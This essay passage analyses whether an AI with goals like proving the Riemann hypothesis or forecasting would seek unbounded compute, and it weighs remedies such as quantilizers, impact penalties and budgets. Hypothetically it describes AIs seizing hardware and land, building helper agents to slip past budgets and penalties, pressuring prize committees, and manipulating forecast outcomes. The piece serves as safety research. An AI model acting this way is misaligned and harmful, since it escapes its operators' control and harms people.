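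An AI that values only the proof doesn't care about rent, but it does care about danger to the proof. If seizing more hardware carries a one-in-a-billion risk that its operators notice and delete everything, that risk slightly outweighs the gain from the second further check. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Running another check is such a choice, but fighting humanity for the hardware would leave more to chance unless the AI were certain to win.

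Whether the AI stops after finding a proof can depend on how its goal is worded. If the goal is for a proof to *exist forever*, people who might delete the file remain a threat, and the AI has reason to keep making backups and building defenses indefinitely. If the goal is only to *have found* a proof, deleting the file later would not undo that success.

The table's sequence also doesn't hold if the checks share flaws, because it depends on every checker having an independent chance of catching an error. If one hundredth of the original doubt comes from a flaw that all the checkers miss, the doubt levels off at about 1 in 100 million, however many times the AI runs them. A mistake in the formal statement is such a flaw, because every checker tests the proof against the same statement. A false memory is another, if the AI reads every result through the same faulty memory.

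Lean had a real case of independent checks failing together in July 2026. Release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug in its *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar demonstrated that a single false proof could exploit both.

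Independent checkers remain useful. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers pointed out that disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But multiplying the checkers' error rates to estimate the chance that they all fail is safe only if nobody is looking for a text that they all wrongly accept. An AI that searches billions of candidates for one that passes every checker may find a flaw the checkers share before it finds a valid proof.

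When checks share a flaw, repeating them is no longer useful, but the AI may still want more compute to design a different kind of check. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. That leaves doubt about the hardware and about set theory itself. An AI that doubted set theory could search its consequences for a contradiction, and if there is none, the search would never end. Bostrom's argument still holds here, but only if more computing could reduce the AI's doubt and the AI gives no weight to any downside of computing more.

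Checking a proof is also useful to the AI only if it could act on finding an error. If the goal is to deliver a correct proof by noon on Friday, nothing the AI does after noon can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. A goal of delivering the proof "as soon as possible" gives weaker protection, because if the AI found an error on Saturday, it could still replace the proof. A goal that repeats, such as proving one new theorem every year, gives even weaker protection, because hardware seized this year would help with next year's theorem.

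### When thinking is no longer worth its cost

Stuart Russell, whose textbook contains the Minsky anecdote, worked out a general rule for when to stop computing. He and Eric Wefald set it out in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each piece of thinking as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the choice the agent makes − cost of the time it takes

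The agent keeps thinking as long as some computation has positive value, then acts. A computation that cannot change the choice has no value, however interesting its result.

Suppose a company rents computers for $10,000 a day to look for a proof worth $1 million. If another day of computing has a 2 percent chance of success, that day is worth $20,000 on average, so the company should continue. Once the chance falls below 1 percent, it should give up, even though it has no proof and more computing might find one. When the company should stop therefore depends on prices as well as on mathematics.

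Following the rule exactly is impractical, because working out the value of every possible computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald instead had the agent estimate the value of one step at a time, as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can make an agent stop too early, the opposite of the error Bostrom's agent makes. For example, an hour spent on a new branch of mathematics may have no chance of producing the proof, although a year might have a good one.

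The rule limits how much compute the AI seeks only if the cost includes what other people lose. The third further check in the table is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent. If the AI must demolish a village to make room for the computer, and the villagers' homes count for even one cent, the check isn't worth running. But if the homes count for nothing and the AI is in no hurry, the cost is zero, and an AI following the same rule would demolish the village.

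An agent that rents its machines automatically bears part of this cost because it has to outbid others who want to use them, while an agent that steals them does not. Diminishing returns and a preference for earlier results also weaken the incentive to continue, but neither turns a positive gain into a loss when the cost is zero.

Designers may be unable to list everything they should penalize, so researchers have looked for limits that do not depend on a complete list.

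### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon observed in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option and usually take one that is good enough. A *satisficer* is an agent that does this, accepting any option that meets a set threshold. If the threshold is a 99.99 percent chance of having a correct proof, an AI that sees a one-in-a-million chance that its proof is wrong has already met it and doesn't need to check again.

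The threshold protects much less while the AI is still looking for an answer. The agent in the earlier example thinks the answer is equally likely to require any order of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁵ operations. With a 10 percent threshold, it would settle for 10³⁰ operations. With a 90 percent threshold, it would want 10⁷⁰, more than the Sun could power in its lifetime, even at the minimum energy per erased bit. A demand for reliability that sounds cautious can therefore cause the catastrophe by itself.

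Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, including rewriting itself as a maximizer, which would do at least as well. If the task is hard, building something that tries as hard as possible may even be the easiest acceptable plan to think of.

Designers can reply by adding a second rule, that the AI picks the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. This removes the indifference that Armstrong's objection depends on, since turning into a maximizer would be among the plans that use the most resources. But the threshold then only determines which plans are acceptable, and the safety comes from the measure of resources, which has to include whatever the AI's successors would use.

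### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more precise compromise in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* starts with a set of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those a research group might draw up, each with a probability of being chosen. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1 in 1,000, it picks from the best 0.1 percent.

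A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, and this guarantee doesn't require a list of possible harms. If 1 in 10 billion of the research group's plans would lead to a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing one. A maximizer has no such limit, because it would always pick a catastrophic plan if that plan ranked first.

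Taking the best of n random samples gives a similar guarantee, since no plan becomes more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single sample. Developers who generate many plans with a language model and select the highest-scoring one are therefore doing something close to quantilization.

A quantilizer may need a weaker guarantee to prove a hard theorem. If one plan in a thousand leads to a proof and the quantilizer ranks plans correctly, setting q to 1 in 1,000 makes success certain. But if only one plan in a million works, the same setting succeeds once in a thousand tries. Lowering q to 1 in a million makes success certain again, but raises the limit on the probability of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000. Keeping q at 1 in 1,000 and running the quantilizer repeatedly also increases the total risk. At a thousand decisions a day, each with a risk of up to 1 in 10 million,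 the risk over a year could reach almost 4 percent.

The original collection of plans may also be less safe than it looks. Human research plans rarely end in disaster, partly because humans can't carry out the disastrous ones. A plan to "get access to every available computer" is harmless in a grant application, but a superintelligence that adopted it might succeed. Taylor's mathematics is sound, but the limit it gives is only as good as the estimate of how often the original plans would cause harm *when this agent carries them out*. Relying on this limit is reasonable for routine problems, where good plans are common and q can be large, but much less so for a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis was.

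### Charging for side effects

Another approach gives the AI a limited task and subtracts a penalty for everything else that it changes. Instead of maximizing the chance of a proof alone, it maximizes

V × p − λ × impact

where p is the chance of success and λ, a number the designers choose, sets the price of a unit of impact. Yudkowsky's alarm based on grams of matter was a crude relative of this idea.

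Impact is difficult to measure. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave an agent a set of additional goals and penalized it for changing its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. This penalty uses instrumental convergence as a safeguard. Seizing a data center would help with nearly any goal, so it would change many of these abilities at once and incur a large penalty. In small simulated worlds, agents with the penalty avoided side effects such as pushing a box into a corner where they could not retrieve it.

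A tiny penalty is enough to stop the endless checking, because any further check gains the AI at most a millionth of V. Stopping the search for a proof is much harder. An AI with a 60 percent chance of success could gain up to 0.4 × V from a planet's worth of hardware, so the penalty for taking the planet has to be about 400,000 times larger than one that would just prevent the first further check. The AI expands if the designers set λ too low, and does nothing if they set it too high, since even ordinary research uses electricity and changes what people know. Designers could start with a very high λ and lower it gradually until the AI does useful work, which is sensible as long as the AI becomes useful at values well above the dangerous ones.

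The penalty must also allow the effects that people want. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes number theory, and an AI penalized for all of that change might hide the proof. But the penalty should not exempt every consequence of the proof, because the AI could then cause harm through what it published.

Armstrong later identified another loophole in penalties based on an agent's own abilities. The agent could stay weak itself and build a second agent to gather power on its behalf. Its own abilities would hardly change, so the penalty would be almost zero. Designers can try to measure the two agents' combined abilities, but they then need a definition of what belongs to the agent, and nobody has one that covers every case.

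### Budgets and helpers

The simplest limit is a fixed budget, such as one week, 100 million tokens or $10,000. Its practical advantage over the other proposals is that the operator doesn't have to build it into the AI's goal. A cloud provider can switch off a machine at the end of the week whatever the AI's goal is.

An agent that breaks into other machines can exceed its budget, which is a failure of enforcement, but an agent can also defeat the purpose of a budget while obeying it. Suppose an AI may use 10²⁸ operations. It could use a millionth of them to write a small program that copies itself onto other computers and continues the search there. The AI would stay well below its limit, even though the program could use any number of operations. If the budget were set in money instead, the AI could persuade an investor to buy the computers.

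The natural reply is to count the helper's compute as the AI's own, which is easy if the AI wrote the program. It is harder if the AI only inspired a company to buy chips, or a student to start a calculation after reading its notes. A very broad rule could make matters worse, because an AI that had to keep every computation it influenced within the limit would have a reason to control the people running them.

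A better solution is to include the limit in the definition of success. A proof would count only if the total computing that produced it stayed below 10²⁸ operations, whoever did the computing. The AI would then have no reason to build a helper that used 10⁴⁰ operations to find one. A deadline works in the same way, because a late proof would not count, no matter who found it. But a deadline alone would still give the AI a reason to use as many machines as possible before time ran out, so the two conditions work best together.

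Putting a limit in the goal works only if the AI really has the goal as written, which current training methods cannot ensure, so the operator still needs to enforce a limit on the hardware. The hardware limit contains the AI if its goal is wrong, and the limit in the goal removes its motive to build helpers if the enforcement has gaps.

### What counts as solved

Whether the work on the Riemann hypothesis is finished also depends on the definition of success. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, has offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. It responded to Alpöge's proof on 4 December 2026, two weeks after the release. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but describes an arduous journey still to come before the proof reaches "the required state of rigorous human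 understanding".

The statement leaves the prize undecided and the existing rules in force, and a machine-checked proof does not yet satisfy those rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board approved in 2018, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and in that time the proof must survive rigorous examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. To judge acceptance, the institute may look at articles, conferences and awards that discuss the work. If it decides to proceed, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. If experts advise that a solution is probably correct, the institute can relax the conditions for an outlet but not the two-year wait. Even with immediate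 publication, Alpöge could not have received the prize before late 2028.

The institute acknowledges that it wrote these rules when formal verification was much less developed. It defends them by saying that they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can establish correctness, but it cannot make anyone understand 17 million lines of code.

An AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis would therefore have different reasons to continue after 20 November 2026, depending on what its goal meant:

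| What "solved" means | What remained to do once Lean had accepted the proof | What more compute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof | Nothing, apart from doubt that it happened | Almost nothing |
| The proof is certainly correct | Further checks, without a natural end | Less with every check |
| The institute awards the prize | Publication, at least two years of scrutiny and a decision | Shorter and clearer versions, but no shorter wait |
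| Mathematicians understand why it is true | Explanation and teaching, with no obvious final stage | Help with explanations, limited by the time people have to study them |

Understanding is the most open-ended of these goals, but it doesn't require turning the solar system into computers. After some point, progress is limited by mathematicians' attention, and an AI can't get more of that by turning mathematicians into hardware. If the goal is acceptance by living experts, the AI has a reason to keep at least those experts alive, which it would not have if the goal were only a proof.

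That protection covers mathematicians better than other people, and an AI that wanted only the prize would need mathematicians only until the institute made its decision. The AI might also find it easier to fake the signs of acceptance than to earn them, by flooding journals with favorable articles or pressuring the committee. Bostrom would call this perverse instantiation. Changing the definition of success can remove the AI's reason to gather endless hardware but still leave it with a reason to manipulate the people who judge its success.

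## Predicting ever more accurately

Unlike an AI searching for a proof, an AI told to predict as accurately as possible has no clear point at which it is finished. A forecast could be better unless it is both certain and right. Prediction therefore looks like an ideal case for premise 2, which says that more compute brings the system closer to its goal. Whether it could justify converting a planet into computers depends on how much of the remaining error more compute can remove.

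### Scoring a forecast

*Log loss* is a standard score for forecasts in the form of probabilities. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −log(probability given to the actual outcome)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance loses 0.22 nats if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. A forecast made with certainty loses nothing if it is right and an infinite amount if it is wrong.

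Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days that look like this one, and no available observation separates the wet days from the dry ones. A forecaster who always says 80 percent has an average log loss of 0.500 nats a day. Saying 70 percent raises the loss to 0.526 and saying 90 percent raises it to 0.545, so 80 percent is the best forecast. Its 0.500 nats are *irreducible error*, the part of a prediction error that no amount of compute can remove. More thinking could reduce the loss of the forecaster who says 70 percent by only 0.026 nats a day.

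A better radar might lower the floor by distinguishing some of the wet days from the dry ones, which more arithmetic on the same observations would not do.

### How error falls with compute

When developers train larger neural networks on more data, the error tends to follow a simple curve called a *scaling law*:

error = L + a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the compute used in training and L is the irreducible error. The second term is the reducible error; a sets its size and the exponent b sets how fast it falls. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits this form to its training runs and estimates L from the shape of the curve.

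With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If the reducible error starts at 1 nat, the first tenfold increase saves 0.109 nats, the second 0.097 and the third 0.086. Each further increase saves something, but the total savings approach a limit of 1 nat.

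Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05 for language models in 2020, using a formula with no floor. Leaving out the floor makes the decline look slower than it is. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits published results for six language models and finds that including a floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

The best-known later formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. It splits the reducible error into one part that falls with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), with an exponent of 0.34, and one that falls with the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.28. If developers divide their compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the reducible error falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15.

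Newer fits vary widely by subject. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) trains models on measurements of individual cells and finds exponents of 0.81 for parameters and 0.57 for data, with a floor of 2.90 nats. For language models, Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of the current design determine the exponents, regardless of the details of the data. In their account, error falls in inverse proportion to a network's width and depth, and to the cube root of training time. If compute is proportional to parameters times training time, the overall exponent is about 1/6.

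| Fit | Exponent for compute | Reducible error removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2020 | 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Language models, Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.15 | 30% | 90 times |
| Language models, theoretical argument, 2026 | 0.17 | 32% | 64 times |
| Single cells, 2026 | 0.33 | 54% | 8 times |

When the exponent is small, extra compute reduces error slowly, so more error is left for a planet-sized computer to remove. A million times more compute would leave half of the reducible error at an exponent of 0.05, but only about 1 percent at the single-cell exponent. A small exponent therefore tends to make an agent stop sooner if it pays for its hardware, but leaves it more to gain if it pays nothing.

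These sums assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond any tested scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between ranges. The floor is also hard to locate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to models of particle collisions and gets a floor close to zero, although the task must have a positive one, because its training runs were too small to reveal it. An agent in that position can't tell how much of its error it could still remove.

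More processors alone are also not enough, because the data term in the Chinchilla formula shrinks only when the amount of data grows. In the single-cell fit, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 2.6 times as many parameters on 3.9 times as many cells. An agent whose goal was to predict biology would soon want laboratories to produce more data as much as it wanted data centers.

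### The ideal predictor

A theoretical limit on how well any system could predict comes from *Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence as follows:

1. Take every program that a universal computer can run. Give each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length.
2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts what has appeared so far.
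3. Give each possible next symbol a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight.

For example, if the data so far is 01010101, a program that repeats "01" forever fits it, and so does one that prints those eight digits and then only ones. The first program is shorter and gets more weight, so the method predicts a 0 next.

The method needs very little data. If a program of k bits can calculate the true probabilities, the method's total log loss over an endless sequence exceeds that of a forecaster who knew those probabilities from the start by at most k bits. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 nats. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this means the method can't be expected to make many more mistakes than the true model does. On tosses of a fair coin, though, it still loses 0.69 nats per toss, as would a forecaster who knew the coin was fair.

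No computer can carry out the method. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) attributes this to programs that never halt, the same obstacle that rules out a general limit on the length of proofs. A real computer can run all programs up to some length for a limited time, then raise both limits. As the limits rise, the weights get closer to the ideal ones, but there is no general way to compute how close they are.

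So an agent that wanted to match the ideal would have a use for more compute however much it already had, and it wouldn't even have a scaling law for estimating how much the next increase would help. The weights also depend on which universal computer defines program length. The usual defense is that different choices lead to the same predictions given enough data, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that this doesn't always hold for computable approximations. Two agents could use the same method with different universal computers, see the same data and never converge on the same predictions.

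Practical methods approach the ideal differently. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the example of minimum description length, which picks the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. Legg notes that the strength of such methods depends on how well they compress, and that they need more data than the ideal does. As with proofs, a better method can improve predictions far more than a bigger machine can.

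### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

The atmosphere obeys known physical laws, and for decades forecasters have used some of the world's largest computers to predict it. Prediction is difficult mainly because small errors grow. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that in large computer models the difference between two simulations with nearly identical starting states generally doubled every two to four days.

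If errors double every three days, extending a useful forecast by one day requires a starting error about 21 percent smaller. Extending it by ten days requires a starting error about ten times smaller, and extending it by 100 days requires one about ten billion times smaller. Nothing described so far prevents a sufficiently determined agent from meeting these requirements and forecasting as far ahead as it likes.

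Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather can be forecast only a limited time ahead. Errors in the position of a storm may take three days to double, but errors in a single cloud grow faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the cloud grow faster still. These errors then spread to larger scales. As forecasters measure finer detail, the remaining errors grow more quickly, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, quotes Lorenz's conclusion that the forecast range "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

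Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and so on. The infinite series sums to 14 days. Lorenz estimated that a model with half the resolution might run ten times faster, so each halving of the width takes roughly ten times the compute. Ten halvings would then take ten billion times the compute and bring the forecast range to within ten minutes of 14 days. An eleventh would add five minutes. The shortfall from 14 days follows a scaling law in compute with an exponent of about 0.3.

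Palmer adds that nobody knows whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property. Jule Charney and colleagues got the well-known figure of two weeks in 1966 only by extrapolating from an early model in which errors doubled every five days.

Better models have given similar answers. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran a leading European forecast model in 2019 with its usual starting uncertainty and with a tenth of it. If errors doubled steadily every three days, the more precise start would extend the forecast by ten days. They found that it added up to five days to a useful range of about ten. In one case, two runs with almost identical starts differed after 15 days about as much as weather from different years.

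Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted conditions reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33 days.

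They could find these starting conditions only because they already knew how the weather had turned out. Each search took about four hours on a single processor, but no amount of hardware could have made it possible on the day of the forecast. The result still bears on Lorenz's argument. If a forecast from some starting conditions stays accurate for a month, then perhaps the atmosphere is predictable for that long, at least in its large-scale patterns.

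The other possibility is that the adjustments made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Most of the improvement did not carry over. At four days, the error fell by 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

Two later studies weaken the case for forecasting weather a month ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends, and traced this to training data that leaves out fast, small-scale motion. Such models are therefore poorly suited to showing that the atmosphere lacks this growth too. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time showed no rapid error growth and forecast usefully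 for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed something like it and forecast usefully for only 2.0 days.

Vonich and Hakim revisited their result in November 2026, in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. Adjusting GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting conditions, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which of them was wrong. When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also helped Pangu-Weather, the benefit to GraphCast fell from 79 percent to 31 percent. They now say their reading of the 30-day forecasts is in doubt because the adjustments may have overfitted, matching one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general. Lorenz's view that the horizon is finite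 remains better supported, although the horizon's exact length is uncertain.

Weather forecasting also shows that estimates of the resources a goal requires can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's AI models do it with about 40 years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today, which is far less efficient than training a neural network. An agent that trusted such an estimate might try to gather vast amounts of data when it needed a better method.

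### A fixed list and an endless stream

An AI that has to forecast 1,000 elections next year can gain only a limited amount from more compute. If its present methods would lose 300 nats in total and 200 of those are irreducible, all the compute in the universe could reduce its loss by at most 100 nats. Once the votes are counted, further computing gains it nothing, just as checking a proof gains nothing after a fixed deadline.

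If the AI never stops forecasting, the total gain from better forecasts can grow without limit, even though the gain on each forecast is limited. If a new data center improves every forecast by 0.001 nats and the AI makes a million forecasts a day, the total improvement is 1,000 nats a day for as long as the data center runs. Over a long enough future, even a tiny improvement per forecast outweighs any fixed sacrifice made to build the data center.

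How the goal combines scores matters just as much. If the AI wants the lowest *average* loss, the total gain is limited again, because the average can't fall below the floor. If it wants the lowest *total* loss, every new question can only add to the total, so the AI does best if nobody asks it anything again. If it earns a point for every forecast that beats a guess, it wants as many questions as possible and behaves much like the paperclip maximizer. All three are natural ways to write down "predict accurately", and a designer could easily pick one without noticing how it differs from the others.

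### Making the world easier to predict

The error floor in a scaling law is fixed only if the forecaster doesn't influence what it predicts. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published in October 2019, is a story about a prediction machine whose forecasts can influence the events they describe, so it can lower its error by changing what happens.

Suppose a widely trusted AI estimates that a bank has a 50 percent chance of failing. If it publishes that figure and the figure stays true, its expected loss is 0.69 nats. If it instead announces a 99 percent chance, frightened customers may withdraw their money and make that figure correct, which lowers the expected loss to 0.06 nats. Without extra hardware, the AI would then have removed more than nine-tenths of an error that more computation alone could not have reduced.

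An AI that can act directly could use cruder methods, such as predicting a room's temperature by controlling the thermostat, or a camera's next picture by covering the lens. People are among the hardest things to predict, so an AI that cared only about its score for predicting events in general might prefer a world with fewer people, or one where those who remain have less freedom. This leads to the same ending as the Riemann story without relying on premise 2, because the AI would want to control events even if more compute were useless to it.

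The problem can also appear when an AI only gives advice. Suppose a company asks what would happen under each of two plans, picks one and then scores the AI on how well it predicted the result. Plan A is a gamble with even odds, while Plan B leads to a mediocre result 95 percent of the time. The AI's expected loss is 0.69 nats if the company picks A and 0.20 if it picks B, so it has an incentive to make A sound worse than it is. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes asking several AIs and scoring them against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. If two equally good forecasters answer honestly, neither gets ahead whichever plan the company picks, so neither has a reason to steer the choice. This method only addresses influence over the company's choice, and would not stop an AI with access to the thermostat from changing the outcome directly.

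### Trained to predict, or wanting to predict

These arguments concern an agent that *wants* low error. Training a model on its prediction score need not produce such an agent, just as rewarding valid proofs need not produce an agent that wants valid proofs. During training, a language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. A separate program calculates the log loss and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The *training objective* is the quantity this program reduces, while the model's *goal*, if it has one, is whatever the finished model acts to bring about. The two can differ, much as many people choose to have no children even though evolution favored ancestors who left many descendants.

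A desire for hardware is even further from anything this training rewards. The developers collect the text in advance, and the model's prediction for one passage can't change the next passage or add a processor to the data center. The developers are the ones who buy more computers because of a scaling law.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses almost exactly this case. The paper calls a predictor *myopic* if it optimizes each prediction separately and never sacrifices one to make later ones easier. According to the paper, a purely predictive model of this kind would never "turn the world into a supercomputer to use for making good predictions", unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. If someone asks a model to continue the log of a power-hungry AI and connects its output to software that carries out commands, an accurate prediction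 could do real damage even though the model has no goals of its own.

But a low training loss doesn't prove that a model is myopic. Hubinger and colleagues list several kinds of system that could predict text well. One models the world and predicts what it will observe. Another aims for long-run accuracy and would make a poor prediction now if that made later ones easier. A third has an unrelated goal and predicts well only so that training doesn't change it. All three could make the same predictions on the training text.

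Hubinger and colleagues think predictive training is more likely than most other kinds to produce a harmless predictor. A model that already understands the world needs little extra machinery to aim at accurate prediction, whereas "satisfy human preferences" is complicated to specify. Training is therefore less likely to produce a model that aims at some simpler substitute, and predicting one token at a time doesn't directly reward long-term plans. But a model that predicts human writing well must be able to represent people who plan years ahead, and they warn that later reinforcement learning could lead the model to use this ability for its own ends.

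I find the objection convincing for a model trained only to predict text, but not for a system that has the goal of making accurate future forecasts and can act to affect their accuracy. A developer could create both conditions on purpose. For example, a trading firm might train an agent on its total forecasting score over a year and let it spend money on servers, data and advertising. The agent could then raise its score by buying more compute or by moving the market.

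## When taking more hardware beats using what is at hand

Premise 4, that the system is able to get more compute, is already true of a forecasting agent whose firm gives it a server budget. The catastrophe requires this premise to stay true up to the scale of a planet, so there must be enough energy and matter within the system's reach and nobody able to stop it. Premise 5 must also hold at every stage, meaning that getting more hardware must serve the goal better than continuing with the machines already running.

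### What sunlight could run

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* which operations this minimum applies to. Flipping a bit need not release any heat in principle, because a second flip restores it. An AND gate turns two inputs into one output, from which both inputs usually can't be recovered, so it loses information and must release heat.

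The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth. At Landauer's limit, the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough to erase 6 × 10³⁷ bits a second. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers, the basic operation of an AI chip, takes on the order of 1,000 logic gates, so we can assume each arithmetic operation erases 1,000 bits.

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips, but a plausible round figure for late 2026 is the equivalent of 50 million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw a kilowatt, including cooling. Together they would perform 5 × 10²² operations a second on 50 gigawatts. The table shows how many tenfold increases separate 50 gigawatts from larger energy supplies.

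| Power supply | Operations per second with today's chips | Tenfold steps above today | Operations per second at Landauer's limit | Tenfold steps above today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts | 5 × 10²² | 0 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5.5 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6.5 | 6 × 10³⁴ | 12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10³⁸ | 16 | 10⁴⁴ | 21 |

Better chips could provide five or six of these steps without any extra power. A system running on one million of the 50 million chips would gain only a factor of 50 by seizing the rest, which is less than two steps. It would have to build everything beyond that, using mines, chip factories and power plants. Premise 4 is therefore mainly a claim about expanding industry rather than breaking into data centers.

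An agent that thinks a proof is equally likely to need any order of magnitude from 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁵ operations would estimate about a 10 percent chance of success from a year on all of today's AI chips. With computers running at Landauer's limit, the chance would rise to 35 percent using a year of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and to 53 percent using a year of the Sun's whole output.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using just reversible operations, which lose no information. Lloyd therefore looked for a more basic limit, and found that quantum mechanics restricts how many operations a given amount of energy can perform each second. One kilogram of matter could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its energy went into computing. That is about 4,000 times the number of bits that the Sun's whole output could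 erase each second at room temperature.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit about a thousand times lower for a computer that performs many steps in parallel, and a billion times lower for one that performs one step at a time. Nobody knows how to build either machine, and Lloyd stresses that such limits may never be reached. But a system that came close to them would gain more computing power from a new way of using one kilogram of matter than from covering a planet in ordinary chips.

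### Land, heat and daylight

The atoms in human bodies are a very poor resource, though people who tell the Riemann story often mention them. The chemical energy in eight billion people equals about half a minute of the sunlight reaching Earth, and their bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass. An expanding system would kill people in other ways long before it had any use for their atoms.

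The AI could start by taking people's land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, estimate that a square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Solar panels that convert a fifth of it would produce an average of 23 watts per square meter, so powering today's hardware, which uses 50 gigawatts, would take about 2,200 square kilometers. After four tenfold increases in the same kind of hardware, the panels would need 22 million square kilometers, more than all the world's cropland, so people would starve at about that point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also estimate that plant and animal matter holds about 10⁸ joules per square meter, so burning all of it would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

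Fusion reactors or solar collectors in space would leave the fields alone but add heat to Earth, because nearly every watt a computer uses turns into heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Adding 1 percent would warm the planet by about 2°C, if the climate responds as it does to carbon dioxide. With today's chips, that would take 24,000 times the present amount of AI hardware. A hundred times that much hardware would double the heat Earth has to shed and raise the average surface temperature to roughly 70°C. More efficient chips would delay this warming, but a system that uses all the power it can get would still cause it.

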